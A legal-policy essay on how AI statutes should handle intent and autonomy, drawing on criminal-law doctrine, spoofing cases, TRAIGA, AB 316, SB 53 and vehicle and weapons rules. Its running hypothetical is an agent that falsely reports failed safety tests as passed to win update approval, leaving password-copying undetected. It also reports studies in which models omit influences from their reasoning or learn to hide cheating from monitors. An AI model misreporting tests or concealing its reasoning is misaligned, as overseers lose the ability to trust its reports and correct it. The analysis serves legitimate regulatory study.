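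Suppose a company uses an agent to run safety tests before each update to a frontier model. One test checks whether the monitoring software notices when the model copies passwords, and it does not. The agent receives this result, as its log shows, but reports that every test passed, and the company installs the update. Nobody told the agent to lie, but the company had trained it with a score that rewarded approved updates. Engineers had also caught it making two similar false reports the month before and had not added a check.

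**The developer's or user's intent.** *A person may not develop, deploy or instruct an AI system with the intent that it misreport the result of a safety test.* This clause does not cover the false report, because nobody at the company wanted it. Changing "with the intent" to "knowingly" would probably not cover it either, because the engineers knew only that the agent might lie again. "Recklessly" might cover it. In the Model Penal Code, a template many US states have drawn on, acting recklessly means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

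**The law could consider the system's purpose, inferred from its behavior.** *A developer must report that its AI system gave a false account of a safety test if, in repeated trials, the system gives such accounts substantially less often when the result they would help bring about is already assured.* Suppose the agent gives a false account in 40 of 100 ordinary reruns, but in only 3 of 100 when a manager has already approved the update. The clause applies, because the agent seems to lie in order to get approval. If it gives a false account in 38 of the 100 reruns with prior approval, the clause does not apply, although the original account was just as false.

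An **objective standard** depends on what a reasonable person would have done or believed, not on what anyone intended. Such a provision could read: *A developer violates this section if its AI system gives a false account of a safety test, and a reasonable developer would have prevented the false account or discovered it before relying on it.* The company would probably be liable, because it had two warnings and could have compared the report with the log. It might not have been liable for the agent's first false report if a reasonable check had missed it.

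A clause can depend on effect alone, without requiring intent: *A developer must report every case in which its AI system records a failed safety test as passed.* The log is enough to prove the false report. The clause would also apply if a broken testing tool had shown the system a pass.

Small changes to the facts produce different results:

| Clause | An engineer orders the false report | The agent lies unprompted, after two warnings | A broken tool shows the agent a pass |
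|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's or user's intent | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| System's purpose | Probably not covered, because the agent would obey even if approval were certain | Covered if reruns confirm the purpose | Not covered |
| Objective standard | Covered | Covered | Not covered, unless the fault was easy to find |
| Effect alone | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Whether the law should require intent, and whose, depends mainly on the duty. Effect alone is a suitable test for a duty to report, because a company can check a log within days and a needless report is a small burden. An objective standard suits fines and compensation, while a prison sentence should require a person's intent or at least recklessness. The system's purpose is a poor test for reporting, since the company would have to run trials to establish it before knowing whether it had to report. Purpose is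 more useful in the investigation that follows, because an agent that lies to get approval needs a different remedy from one that misreads its tools.

### Definitions of intention for machines

Two lines of research try to make the second option workable. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, built his definitions mainly from English and US criminal law. He reasoned that a programmer who relied on legal precedent would be more likely to predict what a court would decide than one who relied on psychology or ethics. Under his definition, a system directly intends a result if four conditions hold:

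- It could have acted differently.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, the action could foreseeably cause the result.
- It aims at the result, or it had an alternative that it could foresee was less likely to cause it.

A person can intend an unlikely result. An assassin who fires from very far away intends to kill even if he expects to miss. Ashton also covers necessary steps toward an intended result, and "oblique" intent, which concerns side effects. Someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, even if the bomb will probably not explode, because the passengers are almost certain to die if the plan works.

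The second half of the fourth condition makes the definition too broad. A patient who has a tooth pulled can foresee pain and could have avoided it by staying at home, so under the definition the patient directly intends the pain. But Ashton uses this pain as an example of oblique intent. A drafter who borrows his definition should keep the requirement of an aim and leave out the alternative.

To apply the definition, an investigator needs the system's own forecasts of what its actions would cause. Ashton considers it an advantage that investigators can examine an algorithm directly, whereas a jury cannot examine a defendant's mind. But he acknowledges that some systems learn to act well without explicitly predicting results. A language model has no readable list of forecasts, so investigators would have to infer them from its internal activity or its behavior.

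Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a behavioral test for intent. A system intended an outcome if it would not have had the same reason to act had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would not have started the fire if the payment had been certain, but he still would have if the destruction of the car had been certain. He therefore intended to get the payment but not to destroy the car.

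For a single outcome, the central condition is that an action *a* was intended to cause an outcome *o* if there was an alternative *b* such that

U(a) ≤ U(b, with o guaranteed)

where U is the score the system can expect. The full definition also covers actions taken for several reasons at once, and removes any outcome that isn't needed to explain the choice.

Suppose the testing agent gets 10 points if the company approves the update and 1 point for an accurate report. Lying earns 10 points and honesty earns 1, so it lies. If approval were guaranteed, honesty would earn 11 points and lying 10, so the agent would report accurately. This shows that it intended to get approval when it lied. It also intended the engineers to believe the false report, because that belief was its means of getting approval. But it did not intend to leave the model unmonitored, because if that outcome were guaranteed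 without approval, honesty would still earn only 1 point and the agent would still lie.

The danger that concerns lawmakers is therefore an unintended side effect under this test. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adapts earlier definitions of the same type to cover side effects. A drafter could also avoid the problem by asking whether the system intended the false belief rather than the danger.

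Investigators usually do not know what a model is trying to maximize, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that relies only on observed behavior. They guarantee an outcome by other means and see whether the model's behavior changes. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, it told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They took this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention.

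Another of their examples shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have recognized this all along, and the mention of C-4 made it put harmlessness before helpfulness. They accept that in that case the teaching may have been intentional.

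To use this test in a legal case, someone must be able to rerun the same model with the same tools, change one fact without giving the model other clues, and repeat the trial often enough to rule out chance. The model may also behave differently if it recognizes the rerun as a test. The proof that behavior reveals intention assumes a system that chooses its best option under every such change, and Ward and colleagues concede that it is unclear how well this describes language models. They also note that the behavioral definition covers a very broad range of systems. A thermostat would arguably intend to warm a room, because it stops heating once the room is warm. A law using the test would need other conditions to exclude simple devices.

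### The case for objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should not look for real intentions in AI. They write that current systems do not have intentions as humans do, so a law that requires intent might give immunity to the people who use them. They propose two solutions. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Lawmakers could hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care. Under either approach, a company should not owe a lower duty because it replaced an employee with an AI agent.

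On one view, the main reason to examine a person's actual state of mind is to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors in threat cases to show that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening the words were, because people might otherwise avoid lawful speech for fear of prosecution. A program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear.

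This argument is convincing for the program but less so for its developer. A developer liable for carelessly allowing false statements about politicians may block accurate ones as well. Ayres and Balkin reply that the public's interest in hearing speech does not normally change the standard. For example, a newspaper that knowingly defames someone is liable even if readers want the story. But this reply does not address the accurate answers a cautious developer would suppress.

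English courts once applied a similar presumption to people. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), the House of Lords held that a person intends what a reasonable person would see as the natural consequences of their action. Ashton recounts that the law soon changed because this test blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. That objection matters little while the presumption applies only to a program, but it matters more if a court attributes the presumed intent to an employee who could go to prison.

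Ayres and Balkin would also treat AI more strictly than people in some cases, applying a test of reasonableness even where the law requires a human to have acted recklessly, knowingly or on purpose. A company does not commit fraud when an employee carelessly misreads a test result, but if its AI agent made the same mistake, the company might be liable as if it had committed fraud. The stricter rule is defensible for compensation, because the company chose to use the agent, but it is too harsh for serious crimes.

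Their premise may weaken as agents improve. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites experiments in which autonomous agents kept pursuing goals and developed new strategies. It proposes factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. But the case for holding companies to an objective standard doesn't depend on whether machines have intentions. If Ward's test showed that the agent lied to get approval, the agent would still have no money to pay damages, so the result would be more useful as evidence that the company should have expected further lies.

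A court could instead ask what a human who took the same actions would have intended. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* warns that this comparison may not work. Agents may soon copy themselves, erase their own memories or deal with hundreds of people at once, and jurors would struggle to imagine a human doing these things. The essay suggests that AI may need its own doctrines for laws with a mental element.

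Objective standards also require someone a court can apply them to. Shruti Rajagopalan, whose paper's abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in a position of responsibility. A statute can reduce this problem by naming a responsible party in advance, such as the company that operates the agent or, if nobody can identify that company, the agent's developer.

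### Market spoofing and the Coscia case

Financial law already bans a kind of automated deception called spoofing, in which traders place orders they plan to cancel so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. The ban, which Congress passed in 2010, covers anyone who places an order "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

The definition needs a mental element because spoofing can look the same as lawful trading. Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, argued in his appeal that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders. A ban that ignored intent and covered every cancelled order would therefore have prohibited most of their orders.

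Coscia's scheme ran for about ten weeks in 2011. To sell five copper contracts, his software offered them slightly above the market price and then placed much larger buy orders at rising prices. The apparent demand pushed the price up until someone bought his five contracts. The software then reversed the process to buy contracts back at a lower price, and cancelled the large orders. A full cycle took about two-thirds of a second, and he made $1.4 million by repeating it tens of thousands of times. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

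Judge Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, upheld the conviction for a federal appeals court. The evidence of intent came from several sources:

- Jeremiah Park, who designed the software, testified that Coscia had asked for it to act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were "used to pump" the market.
- The software cancelled large orders after a short time, when someone filled part of them, or when the small orders were complete.
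- On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61 percent of his small orders but only 0.08 percent of his large ones.
- Only 0.57 percent of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65 percent of those from other high-frequency traders.

When asked why the program cancelled only the large orders, Coscia answered, "That's just how it was programmed." The court treated the program's design as evidence of Coscia's intent when he placed the orders, and did not treat the program as having intentions of its own.

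Coscia also argued that the statute was too vague to enforce. According to Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, traders had complained that its wording could cover many legitimate strategies. The court answered that intent separates spoofing from those strategies. A stop-loss order, which sells a security once it reaches a certain price, may never go through, but the trader wants it to if the price gets there. Coscia never wanted his large orders to go through. The intent requirement therefore narrowed the definition and helped give fair notice.

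The same appeals court went further in *United States v. Smith* (2025). Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* reports that the court held that spoofing is a form of fraud and rejected three former JPMorgan traders' argument that their orders had not misrepresented an essential part of the bargain.

Much of this evidence has an equivalent in AI cases. Investigators can examine the instructions a company gave an agent, the scores it used in training and the messages its engineers sent each other. They can also compare the agent's behavior in different situations, as prosecutors compared Coscia's small and large orders. If the testing agent misreports only the tests that could block an update, random error is an unlikely explanation.

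The comparison fails when nobody designed the behavior. Suppose a firm trains a trading agent by rewarding profit, and the agent learns that placing and cancelling large orders moves prices in its favor. The trading records could look just like Coscia's, but nobody would have discussed decoys or programmed a cancellation rule. Ward's test might show that the agent stops placing large orders once its small order is certain to find a buyer. That would be evidence of the agent's purpose, but the statute applies to a "person". If the firm intended only to make money, prosecutors could not prove that it intended to cancel the orders.

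*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case about automated cryptocurrency trades at roughly 250 times the market rate, left a similar gap. To decide whether one side knew the other was trading by mistake, the Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the software. It could do so because the software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. Ashton notes a commentator's view that a system that learns its own behavior might need different rules.

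The legal position changes once people notice what the agent is doing, because they are then choosing to keep it running. Courts also sometimes treat deliberate ignorance of a fact as knowledge of it. A spoofing rule for learned behavior could therefore combine an effect with an objective standard: *A person may not continue to operate a trading system after the person knows, or reasonably should know, that it regularly places and cancels orders in a way that misleads others about supply or demand.* Unlike the 2010 definition, this clause would cover the trading firm if it ignored the warning signs.

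A mental element is less necessary in a law about test reports than in the spoofing statute. Whether a cancelled order is lawful can depend on the reason for it, but a report that a failed test passed is false whatever the reason. The falsehood already separates the conduct from ordinary work, so the drafter can use intent to set the severity of the consequences.

### Texas's intent-based law and California's AB 316

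The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect on January 1, 2026, relies heavily on the first option. The Texas *Business and Commerce Code* prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, violence or crime. It also bars government bodies from using certain systems "with the intent" to assign people a social score. Its ban on discrimination requires intent too, and a disparate impact (a worse outcome for a protected group) does not prove intent by itself.

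The narrowest provision covers a system developed or deployed with the "sole intent" of infringing constitutional rights. A company that also wanted to make money could argue that infringement was not its only aim. Since almost every commercial product has a second purpose, the clause excludes nearly every case it might have been written to cover. Changing "sole intent" to "substantial intent" would keep the intent requirement and close this gap.

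Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep users talking, and the chatbot learns to agree with them when they describe suicidal plans. TRAIGA's self-harm provision probably does not apply, because the company aimed at longer conversations, not self-harm. The EU ban on manipulation could apply if its other conditions were met, because it covers a technique's "objective, or the effect". TRAIGA's wording is also awkward because a "manner" cannot aim at anything. A court would probably read the phrase as referring to the developer's or deployer's aim, but *with the intent that the system encourage* would be clearer.

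Critics complain that TRAIGA is hard to enforce. The company holds most of the evidence of its intent, and only the attorney general can bring a case. AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025) summarizes the attorney general's power to enforce the law and seek penalties. The attorney general can demand information about a system's purpose, training data and known limitations, but must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

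The complaint is fair for harms that nobody planned, but prosecutors can prove intent without a confession. Coscia's jury inferred his intent from the software's design and his trading records, under the stricter standard of proof for crimes. TRAIGA's intent requirement also protects companies whose general-purpose systems cause harm they did not intend. A legislature that wants to reach careless companies needs to add a negligence rule.

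California's AB 316, which also took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to civil suits over harm that AI allegedly caused. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would fail under this rule.

Under AB 316, a plaintiff must still prove each element of the claim, and a defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. If the unmonitored model in the earlier example stole a customer's passwords, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that the testing agent lied on its own initiative. The developer could argue that nobody could have predicted the lie, although the two earlier false reports would make that difficult.

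AB 316 also doesn't remove the need to prove a mental element where a claim requires one. It would remove a defense if the customer sued for negligence, but a fraud claim would still require proof that someone at the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. AB 316 therefore works best alongside an objective standard and adds little to a statute like TRAIGA.

### A model's written reasoning as evidence

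Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text could be read as the direct evidence of purpose that is otherwise missing. If the testing agent wrote "the update will be delayed if I report this failure, so I will mark it as passed", the sentence would resemble Coscia's request for a decoy. Ward and colleagues saw something similar when they told GPT-4 that a user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, and its behavior confirmed this plan when it moved on to "banana" once the user had done so.

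A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both models are now old, so the percentages are not a guide to current systems, but they show that a model's failure to state a motive is weak evidence that it had none.

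Training can make the omissions worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing about it. OpenAI has since stated that misbehavior has become harder to detect from its models' reasoning. A court in 2026 should therefore be more cautious about a transcript that shows no sign of misbehavior than it might have been a year or two earlier.

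An incriminating transcript deserves more weight than a clean one, but it does not prove intent by itself. The model may have been playing a role, repeating a pattern from its training data or considering an option that it then rejected. Investigators can check by comparing the transcript with the log of what the agent did, and by rerunning the task with approval already assured. If the stated plan matches the logged action, and the model no longer lies when lying serves no purpose, then the transcript, the log and the rerun support one another.

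A plaintiff may also never see the original reasoning unless a court orders its disclosure, because some companies show customers only a summary. Future agents may not produce readable reasoning at all. The Institute for Law & AI expects that agents might soon communicate in artificial languages or reason in "latent space", meaning through internal numbers that they never convert into words.

A statute that made liability depend on what a model wrote would also give developers a reason to train the model to stop writing incriminating sentences while its behavior continued, as happened in Baker's experiment. A safer provision would require developers to keep the original reasoning and action logs for a fixed period after a reportable incident, and to disclose whether they had trained the model on the content of its reasoning. Investigators could then use the reasoning where it was informative,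 and a company could not avoid a reporting duty because the transcript contained no stated motive.

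## Defining autonomous action

Autonomous action here means action a system takes without a person deciding on or supervising it. Drafters need to describe how much people controlled a system's conduct separately from what anyone intended, because a company with no harmful purpose may still set up a system that acts without supervision. SB 53 includes a version of this idea in its definition of catastrophic risk. In other AI statutes, the mention of autonomy often has almost no effect on what the law covers.

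### Autonomy in definitions of AI

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that, among other conditions, is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". Both phrases descend from the 2019 definition by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which ended with the separate sentence "AI systems are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy." *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) traces this and other legal definitions of AI through later statutes.

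The OECD's sentence described AI systems as a group. The EU made it a condition, and California made it a feature of each model. California's wording, read literally, excludes a program whose autonomy never changes. Courts are unlikely to read it that way, but the slip suggests that the drafters did not rely on the phrase to exclude anything.

The EU condition is very easy to meet. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), only a system that works entirely under manual human control fails it. A program that waits for a person to type in every input still passes if it produces an output the person did not exactly specify. The Commission gives an email spam filter as an example of an AI system. The filter counts as autonomous because it sorts each message without anyone's approval.

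A scheduled backup script that copies a company's files at 2 a.m. every night needs less human involvement than a chatbot that waits for each question. The guidelines still exclude the script from the definition of AI because it runs solely on human-written rules. The requirement of inference, rather than autonomy, therefore separates AI from ordinary software. Colorado's 2024 AI Act copied most of the OECD's wording but left out autonomy, and the omission appears to change the status of few systems, if any.

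The phrase causes few problems in a definition of AI, since the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. California's AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming a system's autonomy for harm, can also leave the word undefined, because a broad reading only rules out that defense in more cases. But a law that required developers to report every "autonomous action" of a frontier model would require them to report every reply the model wrote.

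Congress tried a higher threshold in its first statutory definition of AI, in the defense authorization act it passed in 2018. The definition included systems that perform tasks in unpredictable conditions "without significant human oversight". That phrase excluded very little, because a system could also qualify by learning from experience or by fitting one of four other descriptions. Congress left the phrase out of the broader definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

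### Five parts a drafter can specify

Autonomy is easier to regulate when the drafter breaks it into facts that someone can check.

| Part | Question for the drafter | Lower end | Higher end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Who or what begins the task? | A person asks for it | The system begins it unprompted |
| Approval | Which steps need a person's consent? | Every step | None |
| Duration | How much does the system do between checks? | One action | Thousands of actions over several days |
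| Reach | Which tools, accounts and systems can it use? | Read-only access in a test environment | Payments and other companies' systems |
| Reversibility | Can the responsible person undo what it did? | An edit to a document with saved versions | Deletion of the only copy |

Reach and reversibility determine how much damage an agent's autonomy can do, not how autonomous the agent is. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish "agency", an agent's ability to act, from "autonomy", its independence from the user. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background with nobody checking it. An agent that has dozens of tools but asks for feedback before using them has more agency and less autonomy.

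The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), draws the same distinction between "action-space" and autonomy. It grades action-space by which systems an agent can access (a sealed test environment, the organization's own systems or outside services) and by whether it can change data or only read it. A statute could use these distinctions directly. They are less helpful for agents that operate a whole computer through its screen and keyboard, because such an agent can do nearly anything a person could do on that computer without any specially defined tool.

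Each of the other parts is also hard to apply in practice. A script that runs at 2 a.m. starts without anyone present, yet a person chose the time, perhaps years ago. An agent may also receive its task from another agent, which is why Feng and colleagues define a user as "human or AI". Duration is awkward to state in hours because an agent may do in ten minutes what would take an employee a week. A limit on the number of actions is often more informative. Reversibility depends on who has to cooperate. A company can restore a deleted file from its own copy, but it can't get back a payment unless the recipient or the bank agrees.

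### Levels of autonomy for agents

Another approach is to rank whole systems. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to the engineers Sheridan and Verplank, who described ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues use five levels, each named after the user's role. They illustrate the levels with one agent asked for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and change only how the agent involves the user.

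| Level and user's role | How the agent works on the report | Closest category in Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarizes pages on request | Agent proposes, human operates |
| 2. Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over any part | Agent and human collaborate |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for guidance; the user can pause it and request changes | Agent and human collaborate |
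| 4. Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it needs something, such as a password or consent to a serious step | Agent operates, human approves |
| 5. Observer | The agent finishes alone; the user can read its logs and has an emergency off-switch | Agent operates, human observes |

Singapore's categories define collaboration less precisely but approval more concretely. When an agent and a human collaborate, the agent needs consent at significant steps, such as making a payment. When the human only approves, the agent needs consent at critical steps, such as a payment above a preset amount. A legislature could write this distinction into a statute. The framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, although organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

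Levels of autonomy are less suitable as a legal trigger because different scales use the same words and numbers for different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of criteria for agents, sets out a scale on which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2, where it helps when someone calls on it. On Feng's scale, the *user* is the consultant at level 3, and the agent leads the work. Another scale in the review puts a system at level 2 if it can carry out a range of automated tasks, regardless of who is watching. A statute referring to "level 3 autonomy" would have to name the scale and its edition.

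A level also describes how a developer designed a product, not what the product did in a particular incident. An agent at level 4 might ask permission for a hundred payments and then make one without asking. Agents at different levels can also carry nearly the same risk. Feng and colleagues describe one agent that can earn money entirely on its own and another that can do so once its user clicks to approve. The click changes the risk very little, so a safety policy that covered only the first agent would leave out a similar risk from the second.

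Someone would also have to determine an agent's level, and Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which it may operate. The developer would renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment. In their suggested test, testers first run the agent without a user and rate it level 5 if it completes enough of the tasks. If it doesn't, they gradually add help until it succeeds, and they set the level according to the help it needed.

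That procedure works for an agent that stops and waits when it needs consent. But an agent that never consults anyone, and deletes the wrong files as a result, gets a lower rating because it fails the task when working alone, even though it acted with complete independence. The test therefore partly measures competence, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. Autonomy levels could still help a regulator decide how much testing a product needs before release, but a duty that depends on a particular event needs a definition of the action.

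### New York's original wording

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, tried to define autonomous action. It listed a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as one kind of "safety incident". Developers had to report such behavior within 72 hours if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain causes.

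The wording classifies behavior by who started it, and it covers too much. People use agents largely because an agent can choose steps its user never mentioned. If a programmer asks an agent to fix an error and the agent installs a missing software library, the programmer requested the repair but arguably not the installation. Taken literally, the phrase even covers a refusal, because a model that declines to explain how to make nerve gas is not doing what its user requested. Some systems have no user making requests, such as a monitor that a developer runs on a schedule.

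The definition also covers too little. Suppose someone tells an agent to break into a hospital's network and then leaves it running for a week. The agent chooses the targets, writes the attack software and steals the records with nobody supervising it, but the definition excludes these actions because a user requested them. If "user" includes other AI systems, one agent could exclude almost any action from the definition by asking another agent to perform it.

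The condition about critical harm would have excluded the software library and the refusal from the reporting system. But the description of the event excluded very little by itself, so a developer had to judge the risk with little help from it.

In March 2026, New York replaced its list of incidents with one modeled on California's, which has no category for unrequested behavior. The change removed a poorly drafted clause on such behavior, but it also left deception of the developer as the only early warning on the list. The old clause seemed partly aimed at actions that violate instructions or exceed the system's permissions. Those actions belong in the definition of loss of control.

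### "No meaningful human oversight" in SB 53

SB 53's test depends on human supervision, regardless of who made the request. An incident can count toward catastrophic risk if a frontier model, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", engages in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The week-long attack on the hospital could meet this description, even though a person ordered it.

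California's definition is narrower than it may appear, because any meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision takes the conduct outside it. A similar passage in New York's original definition of critical harm mentioned only "no meaningful human intervention". If an operator watched a model carry out an attack without intervening, New York's wording would have covered the conduct, but California's arguably does not, because watching is a form of supervision.

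It is less clear whether a single click of approval has the same effect. Suppose an employee asks an agent to recover money that a supplier owes. The agent displays a plan to review the records, contact the supplier and arrange payment, and the employee clicks "Approve". The agent then finds a leaked password, enters the supplier's bank account and transfers the money. An ordinary debt would fall below SB 53's threshold of $1 billion in damage, but the wording raises the same problem at any scale.

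The click should not take the conduct outside the definition. The company could argue that it was a human intervention, but the better answer is that it was not a *meaningful* one, because the plan did not mention breaking into the account. This result depends entirely on the word "meaningful", which SB 53 does not define, and a developer could reasonably worry that a court would disagree.

The California privacy agency's regulations on automated decisions, in force since January 2026, contain a more specific test. They recognize human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. European data protection regulators similarly refuse to count a "token gesture" as human involvement. The employee had the authority to refuse the plan but could not analyze a step that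 the agent had left out. A drafter could adapt California's test to SB 53 with few changes, mainly by requiring that the review come before the act.

A person may also have the necessary information but no time to use it. Someone who handles 2,000 approval requests in an eight-hour shift has about 14 seconds for each. Feng and colleagues warn that a disengaged user may approve actions without thinking, and that an agent with harmful aims could exploit this. IMDA recommends that organizations monitor how often people override their agents and how quickly they respond. Such records would help a court decide whether approval was meaningful, though a reviewer who never refuses anything may simply have a reliable agent. A company can check whether reviewers are paying attention by inserting requests they should refuse, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to test their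 screeners.

SB 53 also doesn't specify whose oversight counts. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. The company estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made important decisions at perhaps four to six points in each attack. Their approvals were well informed, so on a literal reading they would help exclude the conduct from the definition. It makes little sense for an attacker's close supervision to have that effect. The statute could avoid this by ignoring oversight from anyone taking part in the wrongdoing.

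Any definition that stops applying when a human is involved gives companies a reason to involve one in name only. Ben Winters, in Adams and colleagues' handbook, makes a related complaint about a 2019 federal bill on automated decisions. He thought companies could escape the bill by describing their processes as less automated than they were. But the bill also covered systems that only helped a person decide, so his objection fits SB 53's wording better than the bill's.

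The list of crimes also omits arson. Suppose an agent with permission to run a chemical plant's equipment starts a fire that destroys $2 billion in property but hurts nobody. The agent has not committed a listed crime, and since it had legitimate access, it may not have carried out a cyberattack either. The fire would then have to qualify under another part of the definition, such as evading the developer's or user's control.

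### Vehicles

Regulators of vehicles, weapons and financial markets had to define similar ideas before general-purpose agents were widely used. The best-known scale is J3016, a standard for driving automation from the engineering organization SAE International. Its six levels, from 0 to 5, depend on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, who takes over if the system fails, and where the system can operate.

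At Level 2, the system steers and brakes while the driver monitors the road. At Level 3, the system also monitors the road, but the driver must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such help within its limits, which might be a single mapped district, and a Level 5 system can drive anywhere a person could. The standard avoids the term "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced vehicles follow their users' commands and so do not govern themselves.

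SAE describes J3016 as technical rather than legal, but legislators and agencies have borrowed from it. California's rules for testing automated vehicles have applied to Level 3 and above. Levels work fairly well here because everyone agrees on what the task is, but they still depend on the role the manufacturer assigns to the driver. Tesla told California's motor vehicle department that its software for driving on city streets was Level 2 because a driver had to supervise it. Under that classification, the testing rules did not apply, however much of the driving the software did.

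The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a two-part test instead of levels of driving automation. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if equipment, not an individual, controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A safety driver with hands near the wheel is monitoring in this sense, but an employee who reviews a recording the next day is not.

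This distinction is useful for agents because many companies describe reading the logs afterwards as human oversight. Under a rule like the UK's, only watching in order to step in would count. But an agent can issue hundreds of commands in the second or two that a driver usually has to reach the brake. An AI statute that borrowed the test should also require that the person could have intervened before the act took effect.

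### Weapons

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may track them, time the shot and steer itself to them.

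The directive therefore differs from the UK Act, under which a vehicle is not autonomous if a person is ready to step in. Under the directive, the same readiness does not change a weapon's status. The difference is sensible because a missile may strike before the operator has understood the mistake, and nobody can undo the result. For agents, this suggests that the power to interrupt should count for less as acts become faster or harder to reverse.

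Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous only if it chooses its own targets. A homing missile guides itself, but it is not an autonomous weapon if a person chose the target. The United Kingdom, by contrast, once defined an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher-level intent and direction". In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticized this definition as out of step with those of other governments. A weapon could choose and attack people without any such understanding, so the definition risked excluding the systems that caused the most concern.

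Systems that meet the US definition are legal, but most need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some defensive weapons, such as operator-supervised systems that protect a ship by intercepting incoming missiles. The definition can be clear and fairly broad because the main consequence of meeting it is a review.

### Trading

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, regulates algorithmic trading. It defines this as trading in which a computer algorithm, "with limited or no human intervention", automatically determines details of an order, such as whether to place it and its timing, price or quantity. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to a trading venue, process orders without determining any of those details, confirm orders, or handle completed trades.

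"Limited" human intervention could have caused the same arguments as "meaningful" oversight, but a later EU regulation largely avoided them. Under that regulation, the condition is met if an automated system makes decisions at any of several stages of an order. A system that chooses prices all afternoon therefore still falls within the definition even if a trader approved the overall strategy that morning. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside it, provided that an algorithm does not also execute the trade.

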